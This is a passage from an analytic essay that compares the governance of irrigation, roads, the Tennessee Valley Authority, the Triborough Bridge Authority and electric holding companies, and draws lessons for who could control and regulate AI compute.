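The stronger claim, that irrigation requires concentrated rule, is false. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described several counterexamples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the irrigated plain around Valencia, Spain, the farmers on each canal elect an official to run it. These officials meet as a water court every Thursday outside the cathedral to settle disputes in public. Farmers take water in turn, and each can see whether the neighbour upstream is taking too much. Ostrom wrote that the arrangement was at least 550 years old. In the northern Philippines, farmers' associations rebuild their own river dam after floods destroy it, sometimes several times a year, and each member owes labour in proportion to his share.

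On the five questions, these systems do about as well as any institution could. The users decide on the works, hold the canals in common, allocate the water, watch one another and can replace the officials. Bentzen and colleagues acknowledge Ostrom's cases but consider such arrangements unstable and mostly short-lived, because they depend on continual bargaining and a ruler can seize them. Valencia fits that view poorly, since its farmers went on electing their officials under absolute monarchs and under Franco. The same history shows that a local democracy may have little effect on the country around it.

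Rice farmers in Bali have to control pests as well as share water. If neighbouring fields lie fallow at the same time, pests starve, but if everyone then plants at once, the water runs short. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that farmers' associations agreed on staggered planting schedules through a network of water temples. In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as they could. Pests and water shortages followed, and many farmers went back to the temples' schedules. Some historians think Bali's kings played a larger part in irrigation than Lansing allows, but the episode is still good evidence that central management can be technically worse than local coordination.

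Ostrom chose to study small systems, with 50 to 15,000 users, and picked long-lived ones to explain why they lasted. Her cases therefore show that self-government is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The Dutch water boards are better evidence about scale. They began in the Middle Ages as local bodies for maintaining dykes and draining land, and they still levy their own taxes. Mergers have reduced them from about 2,600 in the mid-twentieth century to 21, which now cover the whole country and some 18 million people. Residents elect most of the members, but landowners dominated the boards for much of their history, and even now farmers and nature organisations have reserved seats. The boards also depend on the national state to enforce their powers.

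### Canals as something people wanted

Shared water problems may explain why some people accepted a government. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) studies southern Iraq, where rivers occasionally burst their banks and within weeks formed a new bed, on average 30 to 40 kilometres away. Before one river shifted around 2850 BCE, farmers along it had drawn its water themselves. After the shift, they needed canals to keep farming, and larger canals required several communities to cooperate.

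Two theories of government therefore lead to opposite predictions. New states should appear where the harvests are still good if powerful groups set up states to seize harvests, but where the river has gone if communities set them up to solve common problems. Allen and colleagues divided the plain into 1,374 squares, five kilometres on a side, and followed them through five archaeological periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water stayed the same.

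Losing the river raised the probability that a square belonged to a state by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 per cent. The increase came entirely from new states, not from old ones expanding. The probability that a canal served the square rose by 40 per cent, and records of tribute became twice as likely in the nearest city. These effects appeared only in areas that had been densely populated before the river moved, where people had more to gain from cooperating.

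Cities such as Uruk had public buildings a thousand years earlier, so these results do not contradict Carneiro's dates. They suggest that irrigation helped spread government, but in a much less despotic way than Wittfogel supposed. The first governments seem to have coordinated the canal work while extended families, or lineages, carried it out. In 5,885 clay tablets, the heads of local lineages and the word for a king both appear more often once a state has formed.

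Allen and colleagues interpret the tribute as payment for a public service, since the land was worth little without water. But it could also have been extraction, because a working canal makes the land worth taxing again and gives somebody control of the water. The archaeological periods last about 240 years each, which is too long to show whether the government, the canal or the tribute came first. The researchers also accept that later rulers could extract wealth using powers that people had granted for coordination.

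*The Origins of Political Institutions*, a study of the same region, argues that drier conditions between 3100 and 2550 BCE reduced the returns from farming and forced the temples to share power with the palaces. The palaces drew more people into farming by offering land in return for army service. When the climate became milder, there was less need to share power. If that is right, ordinary people's bargaining power depended on how much the rulers needed them, and a canal mattered politically because it affected that need.

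### Roads under dictators and elected governments

Studies of roads can compare the same kind of infrastructure under different regimes. *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015) uses data on road spending in Kenya's 41 districts from 1963 to 2011. The central government allocates this money, and most districts have one dominant ethnic group, so the data can be used to check whether presidents favoured districts dominated by their own group. Kenya's regime also changed twice without a change of president. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, banned the opposition in 1969, and Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, allowed other parties to compete again in 1992.

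Burgess and colleagues divided each Kenyan district's share of road spending by its share of the population, so a value of 1 means an equal share. Kenyatta's home districts were at about 1 in the 1960s and rose above 2 within a few years of the switch to one-party rule. After Moi succeeded him in 1978, spending moved to the Kalenjin districts. Their value rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3, then drifted back towards 1 after 1992, while Moi was still in office. Groups that never held the presidency made up 70 per cent of the population and got less than an equal share in every year of autocracy.

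In the regressions, the president's districts received twice their proportional share of spending over the whole period and almost three times under autocracy. Under democracy, the remaining bias was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Burgess and colleagues also simulated a road network that connected the most promising markets and found no ethnic favouritism, so geography does not explain the pattern.

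They conclude that the bias disappears under democracy, but this is a little too strong for their other measure, the length of paved road. By that measure, the estimated bias fell by slightly more than half, and the remaining estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study also covers only two changes of regime in one country, and foreign donors, who had suspended aid in 1991 to press for reform, may also have been monitoring the spending.

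The researchers explain the results with a model in which a president can spend at most θ times the national average per head on any one group. If θ is 1, the president cannot discriminate, and if it is very large, nothing restrains him. In this model, favoured citizens do not gain much because the president taxes them heavily too. They still support him because they fear that a rival group's president would take even more. In Kenya, even a flawed democracy had some effect on allocation. Elections came with a freer press and a more active parliament and judiciary, which presumably lowered θ. Ownership of the roads did not change and a president still allocated the money, but others were better able to inspect his decisions and punish him for them.

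Infrastructure can also strengthen a dictatorship. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) study the German motorways. They compare a one-party election in November 1933 with the August 1934 referendum that made Hitler both chancellor and president. Large-scale work on the motorways began in the months after the election. The data cover 3,231 towns and cities, of which 1,068 were within 20 kilometres of a motorway under construction.

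The closer a town was to the building work, the more its support for the regime rose relative to other towns. Because officials might have routed the roads for political reasons, Voigtländer and Voth calculated the cheapest route between the cities at either end, given the slopes and rivers, and the results held when they used these predicted routes. They estimate that construction won over between 8 and 17 per cent of nearby voters who had opposed the regime. Since only about a tenth of voters nationally voted against it, that is roughly one or two votes in every hundred. National support fell slightly between the two votes, from 92 to 89.9 per cent.

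Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the motorways affected votes because propaganda presented the building sites as proof that the regime could get things done. The effect was negligible in places without radio coverage, and stronger in states where governments had been unstable before 1933. Sections that the government had approved but not started had a similar effect on votes. No stretch of motorway was open by August 1934, so nobody had driven on one. The project employed 59,000 people that month, while unemployment had fallen by about 3.5 million since January 1933, and it fell just as fast in towns far from the construction.

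Neither vote was free. Stormtroopers stood at the polling stations, and people may have voted yes out of fear. But the Nazis were already in power at the first vote, so intimidation could explain the result only if it increased more near the motorways. Voigtländer and Voth found no link between construction and fraud, though they acknowledge that the building sites may have frightened some opponents by making the regime look permanent. Either way, Hitler gained from a project that gave him no control over anything people needed.

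The infrastructure autocrats use to win support can also constrain them. *Autocratic Regime Maintenance and Phasing Out Irrigation Water Subsidies in Iran* (Jamali Jaghdani and Kvartiuk, 2026) argues that the Iranian government keeps irrigation water too cheap because it is concerned about stability. As a result, farmers pump too much groundwater, and reform becomes politically harder. Control of water gives this government less freedom than Wittfogel's theory would suggest.

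### The resource curse and the intelligence curse

Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments than their wealth would predict. The political argument is that a government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, who can demand schools, courts and a vote in return for their money. If a government can pay its soldiers and supporters from a large oil income instead, it has less reason to educate people and less to fear if they withhold their taxes.

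The evidence on whether oil makes countries more autocratic is mixed. In the irrigation study, oil production was associated with lower democracy scores in some regressions but not others. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods in a 2011 article and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil fields and took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. In their view, who receives the income matters more than how much oil a country has.

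In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago applies the argument to AI. Once AI can replace most workers, states and companies will earn their income from AI systems instead of from people. Spending on education, wages and welfare will then bring them no return, so they will stop it, and people will be unable to support themselves. The longer essay series of the same name predicts that existing power structures could then become permanent, with no social mobility.

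This argument assumes that AI will replace nearly all labour, which is a much larger assumption than scarce or expensive compute. It also assumes that governments look after people mainly out of self-interest. Pensions are a problem for that second assumption, since democracies spend heavily on citizens who will never work again, mostly because those citizens vote. A defender could answer that workers won the vote because states and employers needed them, and that they may lose it if that need disappears.

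One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of good institutions. The reader also doubted the scenario, because it seems to require AI progress to stop just when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous, with several actors still at about the same level. The objection about Norway is fair, but it weakens the proposed remedy more than the diagnosis. Norway had been a functioning democracy for decades before it found oil, so its example is most encouraging for countries whose institutions are already strong when the new income arrives.

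### How well compute fits the comparison

A canal gate is a chokepoint because the farmers below it have no other source of water, whereas someone who loses access to one cloud company can usually turn to another, at least for modest amounts of compute. The supply of chips is a closer equivalent to the gate, since it is far more concentrated than their ownership. Compute is easier to control than water in one respect, because an owner can close an account without posting guards. But the amount of compute a customer uses is a worse guide to what they can afford to pay than the height of the Nile was for farmers, because the same number of chip-hours may produce a valuable drug or a failed experiment.

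**Revenue.** Oil is very profitable where it costs little to extract, whereas AI compute is expensive to provide and the income goes first to private companies. No government currently depends on this income. By Andersen and Ross's reasoning, the resource curse would become a serious risk if a state drew most of its budget from AI, whether through taxes on a few companies or through ownership. The companies, however, need customers who can pay. If wages collapsed, they would lose many of those customers, unless the owners of AI systems could earn enough by trading with one another.

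**Dependence on labour.** The irrigation and oil theories differ on how much those in power need workers. Landlords in dry countries needed people to dig canals and work the fields, and used control of water to keep them. Oil states need few workers and can neglect everyone else. A data centre, like an oil field, takes many people to build and few to run. Unlike oil, though, AI could reduce the need for workers throughout the economy, including the clerks and soldiers on whom rulers have always relied, while those same people came to depend on AI for services. That combination would be worse than either historical case, but it would require far more capable and widespread automation than a large stock of chips implies.

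**Obsolescence.** The Nile flooded every year for thousands of years, and the irrigation study attributes its results to landownership that developed over a similar span. AI servers last only a few years, and if world capacity kept doubling every seven months, the share held by an owner who stopped buying chips would fall by a factor of about 35 in three years. Because owners have to keep buying, suppliers, lenders and legislatures get repeated chances to set conditions. This makes a hereditary compute elite on the Persian model unlikely, but it gives less protection against a company that uses a brief lead to gain a more lasting form of power.

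Being able to move elsewhere helps both the users and the owners of compute. Farmers could not take a canal with them, and Allen and colleagues suggest that states were rare in early history partly because people could often migrate or become nomads. Users of compute can switch to foreign suppliers without leaving home, as Chinese companies did when they rented chips abroad, provided that a foreign government allows it. This weakens the owners' hold over them. But owners can also choose among jurisdictions before they build, whereas an oil company has to go where the oil is. A government that wants to tax compute or attach public conditions to it therefore has less bargaining power than an oil state until the data center is built and connected to power.

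## The Tennessee Valley Authority and Triborough: public corporations at arm's length from voters

A government that doubts it can tax or regulate a private owner of infrastructure may decide to own the infrastructure itself. How much control voters then have depends on how the government sets up the body that owns it. In the twentieth century, American governments often used public corporations, which have their own legal identity, budget and staff and operate outside the ordinary departments. Supporters wanted to keep politicians out of engineering and hiring decisions, so some distance from voters was deliberate. Two of the best-studied examples are the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that is now the country's largest public utility, and the Triborough Bridge Authority, which Robert Moses controlled in New York from the mid-1930s until 1968.

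### The 1933 Act

Congress created TVA in May 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, make fertiliser and develop a region where income per head was about half the national average. The law, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (1933), treated electricity almost as a by-product and called it "surplus power". The president appointed three directors for nine-year terms with the Senate's consent, and the valley's residents did not elect them. Each director had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom of this Act", could own no stake in a power company and had to hire staff on merit. Congress could remove a director by a vote of both houses. The Comptroller General, the federal government's auditor, had to check the accounts at least once a year and leave a copy of his report at TVA's head office for the public to read.

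Congress paid for the first dams, and the law also let the board borrow up to $50 million on the credit of the United States (Milestone Documents, *Tennessee Valley Authority Act*, 1933). TVA owed the Treasury its net earnings, minus whatever the board judged necessary for operating capital or spent on new construction, so the board largely decided how much to hand over. Barnes points out in *TVA After 40 Years* that TVA could spend its own revenue without asking Congress or the Budget Bureau. In 1959 Congress let TVA sell bonds backed by its power revenue and stopped funding the power programme. By then the power programme cost about $187 million a year to operate, and TVA's other work cost $29 million.

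TVA sells most of its power wholesale to local distributors, and the Act gave states, counties, towns and non-profit cooperatives priority over private companies. It intended the power mainly for households and farms. Sales to industry were "a secondary purpose", meant mostly to provide steady demand and income that would keep household prices low. A town that bought TVA power had to charge all customers of the same class the same rate. A private company that resold it had to accept TVA's price ceiling and could lose its supply on five years' notice if public distributors needed the power.

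These rules gave a public body full authority to allocate the electricity, but they did not determine who would end up using it. By the mid-1950s federal agencies were taking more than half of TVA's electricity, mainly to enrich uranium.

### Lilienthal's grass-roots democracy

David Lilienthal, one of TVA's first three directors and its chairman from 1941, argued that TVA had found a way to make a large technical agency democratic. In *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944), he wrote that its officials worked in the region rather than in Washington and that local people took part through their own institutions. His main example, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*, was the rural electric cooperative, which farmers set up and owned to bring power to their homes. He wrote that thousands of them sometimes came to cooperative meetings. TVA also started library services on the condition that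 counties would later take them over.

Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* calls Lilienthal's book partly a work of propaganda. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, wanted to absorb TVA's work into his department, and presenting TVA as locally rooted helped Lilienthal prevent this. The article describes TVA instead as a disciplined, centralised bureaucracy that handed over parks and libraries but kept dams and power stations within its own chain of command. During the war, TVA built the Douglas Dam over the objections of Tennessee's senior senator.

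The cooperatives were still democratic, since their members elected the boards and could argue about local service. But TVA set the wholesale price of their power and decided which plants to build, so democratic control extended only to local distribution.

### Selznick and co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick tested the grass-roots claim by studying TVA's farm programme. In 1942 and 1943 he interviewed staff at TVA and the agricultural colleges and read the authority's files. He published the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

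Selznick's central concept is co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to ward off threats to its stability or survival. In formal co-optation, outsiders appear to share authority and do some of the administrative work, but the organisation keeps the decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives a powerful outside group real influence over policy, usually without admitting it. Selznick found the formal kind in the farmers' associations that TVA helped to organise. By 1949 such associations covered 115 of the valley's 125 counties, and their main activity was buying and handling fertiliser.

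The informal kind involved the land-grant colleges, state institutions that taught agriculture and employed an adviser, or county agent, in most rural counties. Harcourt Morgan, one of TVA's first three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee. Under his guidance TVA ran its farm programme through the colleges instead of building its own service. The county agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which prosperous farmers had strong influence. The agents helped choose the farms that received TVA's free fertiliser for demonstrations, and they tended to work with landowning farmers who were already doing well.

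Black farmers and tenants got much less. TVA dealt with the white colleges and left out the black ones, although many of the valley's poorest farmers were black. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes Morgan as reluctant to back programmes for tenants, small landowners and black residents if the programmes might provoke large landowners and white racists. Selznick also found that TVA's agricultural staff sided with the colleges against two other federal agencies, the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration. The Farm Security Administration lent money to poor farmers, and the Farm Bureau wanted to abolish it.

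The clearest change of policy concerned land around the reservoirs. TVA first planned to buy a wide strip along the shore and keep it in public ownership for conservation and recreation. The agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private hands, and TVA began buying as little as it could. Private owners could then keep land that gained value from a lake built with public money. In Selznick's view, TVA in return gained allies in Congress who protected its power programme from the private utilities. Lilienthal and Morgan generally supported each other on the board, and each got his way in his own field.

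Selznick's critics mostly accept these facts but dispute his explanation. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on the forces that defeat democracy inside organisations and hardly asked which forces sustain it. In *Power Plays* (1997), Richard Colignon reanalysed TVA's early years as a struggle between policy networks, which the winners pursued ruthlessly. On this reading, it is misleading to say that an organisation adapted to survive, because particular people won and others lost. The 1933 Act gives Colignon some support. It directed the board to distribute fertiliser through "county demonstration agents, agricultural colleges, or otherwise", so the colleges had a place in the programme before TVA employed anyone. Roosevelt then gave their ally one of the board's three seats.

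Selznick's evidence also comes from only one part of TVA, the farm programme, where the authority gave away real power. It is of little use for understanding how TVA ran electricity, where it gave away hardly any. The difference makes sense because TVA's leaders cared less about the farm programme than about electricity.

Selznick did not reject co-optation altogether. In a talk fifty years later, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), he warned against letting it compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

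### Who gained from the dams and who moved

TVA did a great deal for the region, though economists disagree about how much of the region's growth came from the dams. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti compared TVA counties with similar counties, including some in river authorities that Congress had considered but never created. They found in 2014 that manufacturing employment grew faster in TVA counties, by roughly 6 per cent per decade between 1940 and 1960 and about 3 per cent over the following forty years, after most federal subsidies had ended. The early gains in farm employment disappeared. They estimated that TVA's infrastructure raised national productivity by enough to cover its cost, but that the further gains from industry clustering in the valley came at the expense of other regions. In another 2014 study, Carl Kitchens found little evidence that TVA's electricity alone sped up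 local growth before 1955.

The reservoirs displaced roughly 15,000 families. Norris, the first dam, alone forced out about 2,900, and workers moved some 5,000 graves. TVA had unusually strong powers to take land. It chose what it needed, used its own appraisers and made the owner a single offer, according to Facing South (1995). If the owner refused, TVA could take possession at once. A federal court then appointed three commissioners to set the price, without the jury that owners could request in most other American compulsory purchase cases. The commissioners had to come from outside the district, which protected them from local pressure but also kept the valley's residents out of the decision. At Norris, the head land buyer hesitated to use these powers in full, and some owners managed to haggle.

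Tenants fared worse because TVA paid for land and they owned none. The authority offered them advice on moving but little else. It also built a model town for its workers at Norris and refused to let black families live there.

### Control from Washington

Most of the outsiders who have been able to overrule TVA have been in Washington. Roosevelt dismissed the first chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938 after Morgan publicly accused his fellow directors of dishonesty and would not substantiate the charge to the president. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam, then almost finished, because it threatened a small endangered fish. A committee of senior federal officials unanimously concluded that even completing the dam would cost more than it was worth. Elected legislators made the final decision to save the project. Congress exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish in an amendment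 to a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates in 1979.

TVA's board now has nine part-time seats and needs five members for a quorum. In 2025 President Trump dismissed enough directors to leave it without a quorum. By August 2026, when the board approved a draft plan that could add up to 26 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2040, he had appointed every sitting member, according to Eggers (2026), *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels*. Eggers calls the board TVA's only regulator because no state commission reviews its plans or prices. Four of Trump's nominees gave money to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republicans while their confirmations were under way, according to Bose (2026), *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies*. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026) lists another nomination on 3 December.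 The board will probably lose its quorum again in January, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026).

Voters control TVA indirectly, by electing the president who appoints and can dismiss its directors. But TVA serves about ten million people, roughly 3 per cent of the US population, and few Americans choose a president based on TVA policy. A new president can therefore reverse the board's direction with little regard for what TVA's customers want.

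### How Triborough escaped the mayor

The New York legislature set up the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge connecting Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. The authority could not levy taxes. It borrowed money and repaid it from tolls, and by law it was to close once it had paid off the bridge. Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Robert Moses, who already ran the city's parks, made this temporary body permanent.

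The Triborough Bridge opened in 1936 and earned much more than it needed to pay its lenders. In the late 1930s Robert Moses drafted amendments that let the authority replace old bonds with new ones and spend the proceeds on further projects. The authority could therefore stay in debt indefinitely. At 4 per cent interest over forty years, each million dollars of yearly surplus can service about $20 million of new debt.

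New York then made the authority's powers part of a contract with its bondholders. The state promised not to "limit or alter" the authority's rights to operate its crossings and set tolls until the authority had repaid them in full. This promise is still in state law (New York State Senate, *Agreement of the state*). A legislature can normally repeal what an earlier one enacted, but this promise bound it to private investors, because the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Each new issue of bonds extended the promise.

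The state also promised not to allow competing crossings, so drivers who disliked the tolls could not expect the city to build a free bridge nearby. For the Triborough Bridge and its neighbours, the promise ruled out any new road across the East River north of 73rd Street. A later clause covered New York Bay and the river south of the Queensboro Bridge, but still allowed railway crossings.

The mayor appointed the authority's three members, but they served fixed six-year terms and he could not dismiss one just over a policy disagreement. He also needed Moses's money. In 1939 Mayor Fiorello La Guardia wanted a tunnel between Brooklyn and Manhattan, which the city could not afford. Moses offered to pay for a crossing if it was a bridge, and La Guardia felt he had to agree. The federal government then vetoed the bridge when the War Department refused permission, officially because an enemy might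 bomb it and block access to the navy yard.

State politicians eventually ended the arrangement. Moses offered his resignation from several state posts as a threat, and Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted it in 1962, but Moses kept Triborough. Rockefeller wanted its toll surplus for the subways and commuter railways, and in 1967 the legislature agreed to merge it into a new Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). The Chase Manhattan Bank, run by the governor's brother David, sued on behalf of the bondholders, arguing that the merger broke the state's promise. The two sides settled early in 1968, with the bondholders receiving an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest. Moses lost his position that March.

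Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the merger was lawful. A similar case reached the Supreme Court in 1977, after New York and New Jersey repealed a 1962 promise that limited how much the Port Authority, another toll-funded body, could spend on passenger railways. The Court restored the promise. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, a state may impair such a contract only if this is "both reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose", and the two states could have used milder measures. If a court had decided the Chase case under that standard, the bondholders might have won.

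The merger changed who spent the tolls, which have helped pay for public transport ever since, but it left the legal device in place. New York State Senate's *Agreement of the state* (2014), a section of the MTA's law, contains a similar pledge to investors and names Triborough alongside the transit agencies.

### The argument over Caro

Caro portrays Moses as using these powers to build highways through working-class districts with little regard for the people in the way. Caro estimated that the highways alone forced 250,000 people from their homes. Moses published an angry reply in 1974, and historians have since challenged the book more carefully.

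Joel Schwartz argued in *The New York Approach* (1993) that the city's liberals, universities and civic leaders also wanted slum clearance and share responsibility for it. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson pointed out that other American cities also used federal money to build highways through poor districts, without anyone like Moses. Jackson thought that New York could not have recovered from its later decline without what Moses built. Scholars also dispute Caro's claim that Moses kept the bridges over the Long Island parkways low so that buses carrying poor and black New Yorkers could not reach his beaches. Winner made the story famous as an example of politics built into physical structures. Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the parkways banned buses anyway. Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges and found them lower than those on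 comparable parkways, which fits Caro's account but doesn't prove the motive.

These criticisms leave Caro's account of the bonds and covenants largely intact, but they reduce how much of Moses's power those devices explain. If the city's elected officials and civic leaders wanted much of what Moses built, they seldom tried to stop him, and his legal defences were seldom tested. In both confrontations above where another government was determined to win, it did, although in the second the bondholders had to be paid. The covenants made political control of Triborough slow and expensive, but not impossible.

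### The five questions

| Question | TVA | Triborough under Moses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether it is built? | Congress while it paid for the dams; mostly the appointed board for power plants since 1959 | The authority, within state law and with federal permission to cross navigable water |
| Who owns it? | The United States, with TVA as its agent | Public bodies, with bondholders holding a claim on the tolls |
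| Who allocates its use? | TVA, under preferences set by Congress; local distributors serve most customers | Any permitted driver could pay and cross; the authority set the tolls and spent the surplus |
| Who can inspect it? | Congress and federal auditors, with published reports | Mainly the bondholders' trustee; Moses kept reporters and city officials away from the records |
| Who can stop or change it? | The president, Congress and the courts | Federal officials for individual crossings; the governor and legislature, at the price of satisfying bondholders |

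TVA does better than Triborough on the last three questions, mainly because Congress wrote rules about customers and audits into the founding law and never promised investors that it wouldn't change them. On the first question, neither body gave the people living near its projects much say.

### Mechanisms that a compute authority could share

Much of this had little to do with water or traffic. A corporation that earns its own money, for example, avoids the yearly budget vote, when legislators can most easily impose conditions. The Port Authority went further in 1931 by pooling the surpluses from all its crossings into one reserve for bondholders (1977 judgment, FindLaw), so a profitable tunnel could support weaker bridges. Independent revenue also gives a corporation a reason to please the customers who pay it. TVA took in $10 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year,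 and *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income* (DiGangi, 2026) attributes the rise in its profit to data centres. TVA supplies xAI's Memphis site, among others, even though its founding law put households first. A public compute agency funded by selling chip time would have the same reason to please its largest customers.

Long contracts can bind customers as well as legislatures. In 2019 TVA offered its local distributors a discount of about 3 per cent on wholesale power if they signed twenty-year agreements that renew every year. A distributor that wants to leave must give twenty years' notice. Nearly all of them signed, including many with elected boards or councils, which gave up a choice their successors would otherwise have had. Such long commitments may be harder to maintain for compute than for dams or bridges. Lenders will not wait forty years for repayment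 on short-lived servers, so promises to them should expire sooner. But Triborough extended its promises by issuing new bonds before the old ones ran out, and an agency that constantly needed new chips would have many chances to do the same.

Control of expertise is harder to judge because it was also why TVA worked. The authority tested even its labourers before hiring them, built its dams with its own staff and tracked the cost of each team's work. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) takes figures from an older survey in which TVA's dams overran their budgets by 22 per cent, compared with 124 per cent for those of the US Army Corps of Engineers before 1951. Moses had a similar advantage. When federal money became available in the 1930s, his engineers had finished plans ready and other departments often did not. Outsiders find it difficult to challenge such bodies. Even the directors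 who are supposed to oversee TVA may depend on its staff for information, since the staff train them. Such a body can also keep its independence after its skill declines. By the 1970s TVA's engineering had become so poor that all its nuclear reactors ran badly over budget, according to Asterisk, but it still had the freedom that it had earned with the dams.

The farm programme Selznick studied shows the risk of inviting only groups that are already organised to take part. A compute agency that let universities and established AI firms allocate its machines might be very popular with both and do little for anyone else. *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert 1996) describes a broader attempt by the US Department of Agriculture in the late 1930s, a county planning programme that brought ordinary farmers and experts together to discuss what policy should be as well as how to carry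 it out. The Farm Bureau opposed the programme, and Congress ended its funding in 1942.

Elections are a more durable way to widen participation, and some American public utilities already hold them. Public or cooperative utilities supply every electricity customer in Nebraska, and voters there directly elect the boards of the two largest.

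## Electric holding companies and the proposal to regulate compute as a utility

Most Americans buy their electricity from private companies. By 1930, a few holding companies controlled most of these suppliers. Under a 1935 law, federal officials broke up the holding companies but left the power stations in private hands. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes rules from the same legal tradition for AI compute. The electricity industry is the obvious place to check how well such rules work.

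### How a few groups came to control electric power

Generators, like data centres, cost nearly as much when idle as when busy, so an early power company that found customers for every hour of the day could undercut its rivals. Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago company in 1892 and did this especially well. He sold cheap power to tram lines, bought his competitors and ordered ever larger turbines. By 1930 his companies supplied customers in about thirty states.

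The economics of generators explain why one company came to dominate Chicago, but not why the same group owned utilities in Maine and Texas. Even in 1935, most power plants were small and isolated, and nobody could send power very far at a reasonable cost, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff study from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. National concentration came from finance. Generating capacity doubled about every five years between 1902 and 1927, and small utilities struggled to pay for that growth. Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, bought control of these utilities and raised money by selling their own securities. They also sold the utilities engineering and management services, and the bankers who placed the securities earned commissions.

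In 1928 the Senate told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate electric holding companies, and the investigation took seven years. The FTC found that 16 groups generated 76.4 per cent of the electricity from privately owned utilities between 1929 and 1932, and that three groups generated 44.5 per cent.

### A pyramid in numbers

Suppose a group of operating companies, which run power stations and wires, has assets of $1 billion. Bonds fund 60 per cent of the assets, preferred shares without votes fund 20 per cent, and ordinary voting shares fund the rest. Control requires just over half the voting shares, worth about $100 million. A holding company can buy those shares with money raised in the same proportions, and a second holding company can then buy control of the first.

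| Level | Assets | Bonds | Non-voting preferred shares | Voting shares | Cost of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating companies | $1,000m | $600m | $200m | $200m | $100m |
| Lower holding company | $100m | $60m | $20m | $20m | $10m |
| Upper holding company | $10m | $6m | $2m | $2m | $1m |

An investor with $1 million controls $1 billion of assets through three levels of companies. If voting shares make up a fraction v of each company's capital and control takes a fraction s of those shares, an investor using n levels needs (v × s)ⁿ of the total assets. Here v × s is 0.1, so with three levels the investor needs a thousandth of the assets.

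Real pyramids were only slightly less extreme. The SEC study reports that in 1931 the controlling shares of five utility groups were worth less than 1 per cent of each group's assets. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) found that American business groups usually held large stakes in the listed companies below them, averaging around 70 per cent of the ordinary shares. One big utility group, North American, held at least 79 per cent in eight of its ten direct subsidiaries, according to a Supreme Court judgment on FindLaw. In the example, raising each stake from 50 to 70 per cent would increase the investor's outlay only from $1 million to about $2.7 million. The outlay is small mainly because of the bonds and non-voting shares.

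They also made the structure fragile. Suppose the operating companies earn 6 per cent on their assets, or $60 million, while bonds pay 5 per cent and preferred shares 6 per cent. After each level has paid its bondholders and preferred shareholders, the investor at the top receives about $990,000 a year on an investment of $1 million. If earnings fall by a fifth, the operating companies can still pay their creditors, but the lower holding company receives just enough to pay interest on its bonds, so the upper one receives nothing and defaults. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies went bankrupt and another 23 defaulted on interest. Some operating companies also failed.

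### Insull's fall and the industry's politics

In 1928 and 1929 Insull added two investment companies to the top of his pyramid of holding companies to keep control from a rival investor, Cyrus Eaton. They bought Eaton out in 1930 for $56 million, largely with loans, and pledged their shares in Insull's utilities as security. When share prices kept falling, the banks took the pledged shares, and the main holding companies went into receivership in April 1932. Chicago kept its electricity because the city's operating companies were sound. Insull fled to Europe, came back under arrest in 1934 and was acquitted in three trials. Many of the small investors in his securities, including some of his customers and employees, lost their savings.

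State regulators could do little about this. A state commission set rates for the operating company in its state but usually had no authority over the parent. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate wholesale power sales across state lines. In its annual report for 1935, the FTC complained that operating companies had signed away so many functions that each state was left with "only a hollow corporate shell". It found that holding companies had in some cases charged their own utilities 50 to over 300 per cent more than the services cost to provide.

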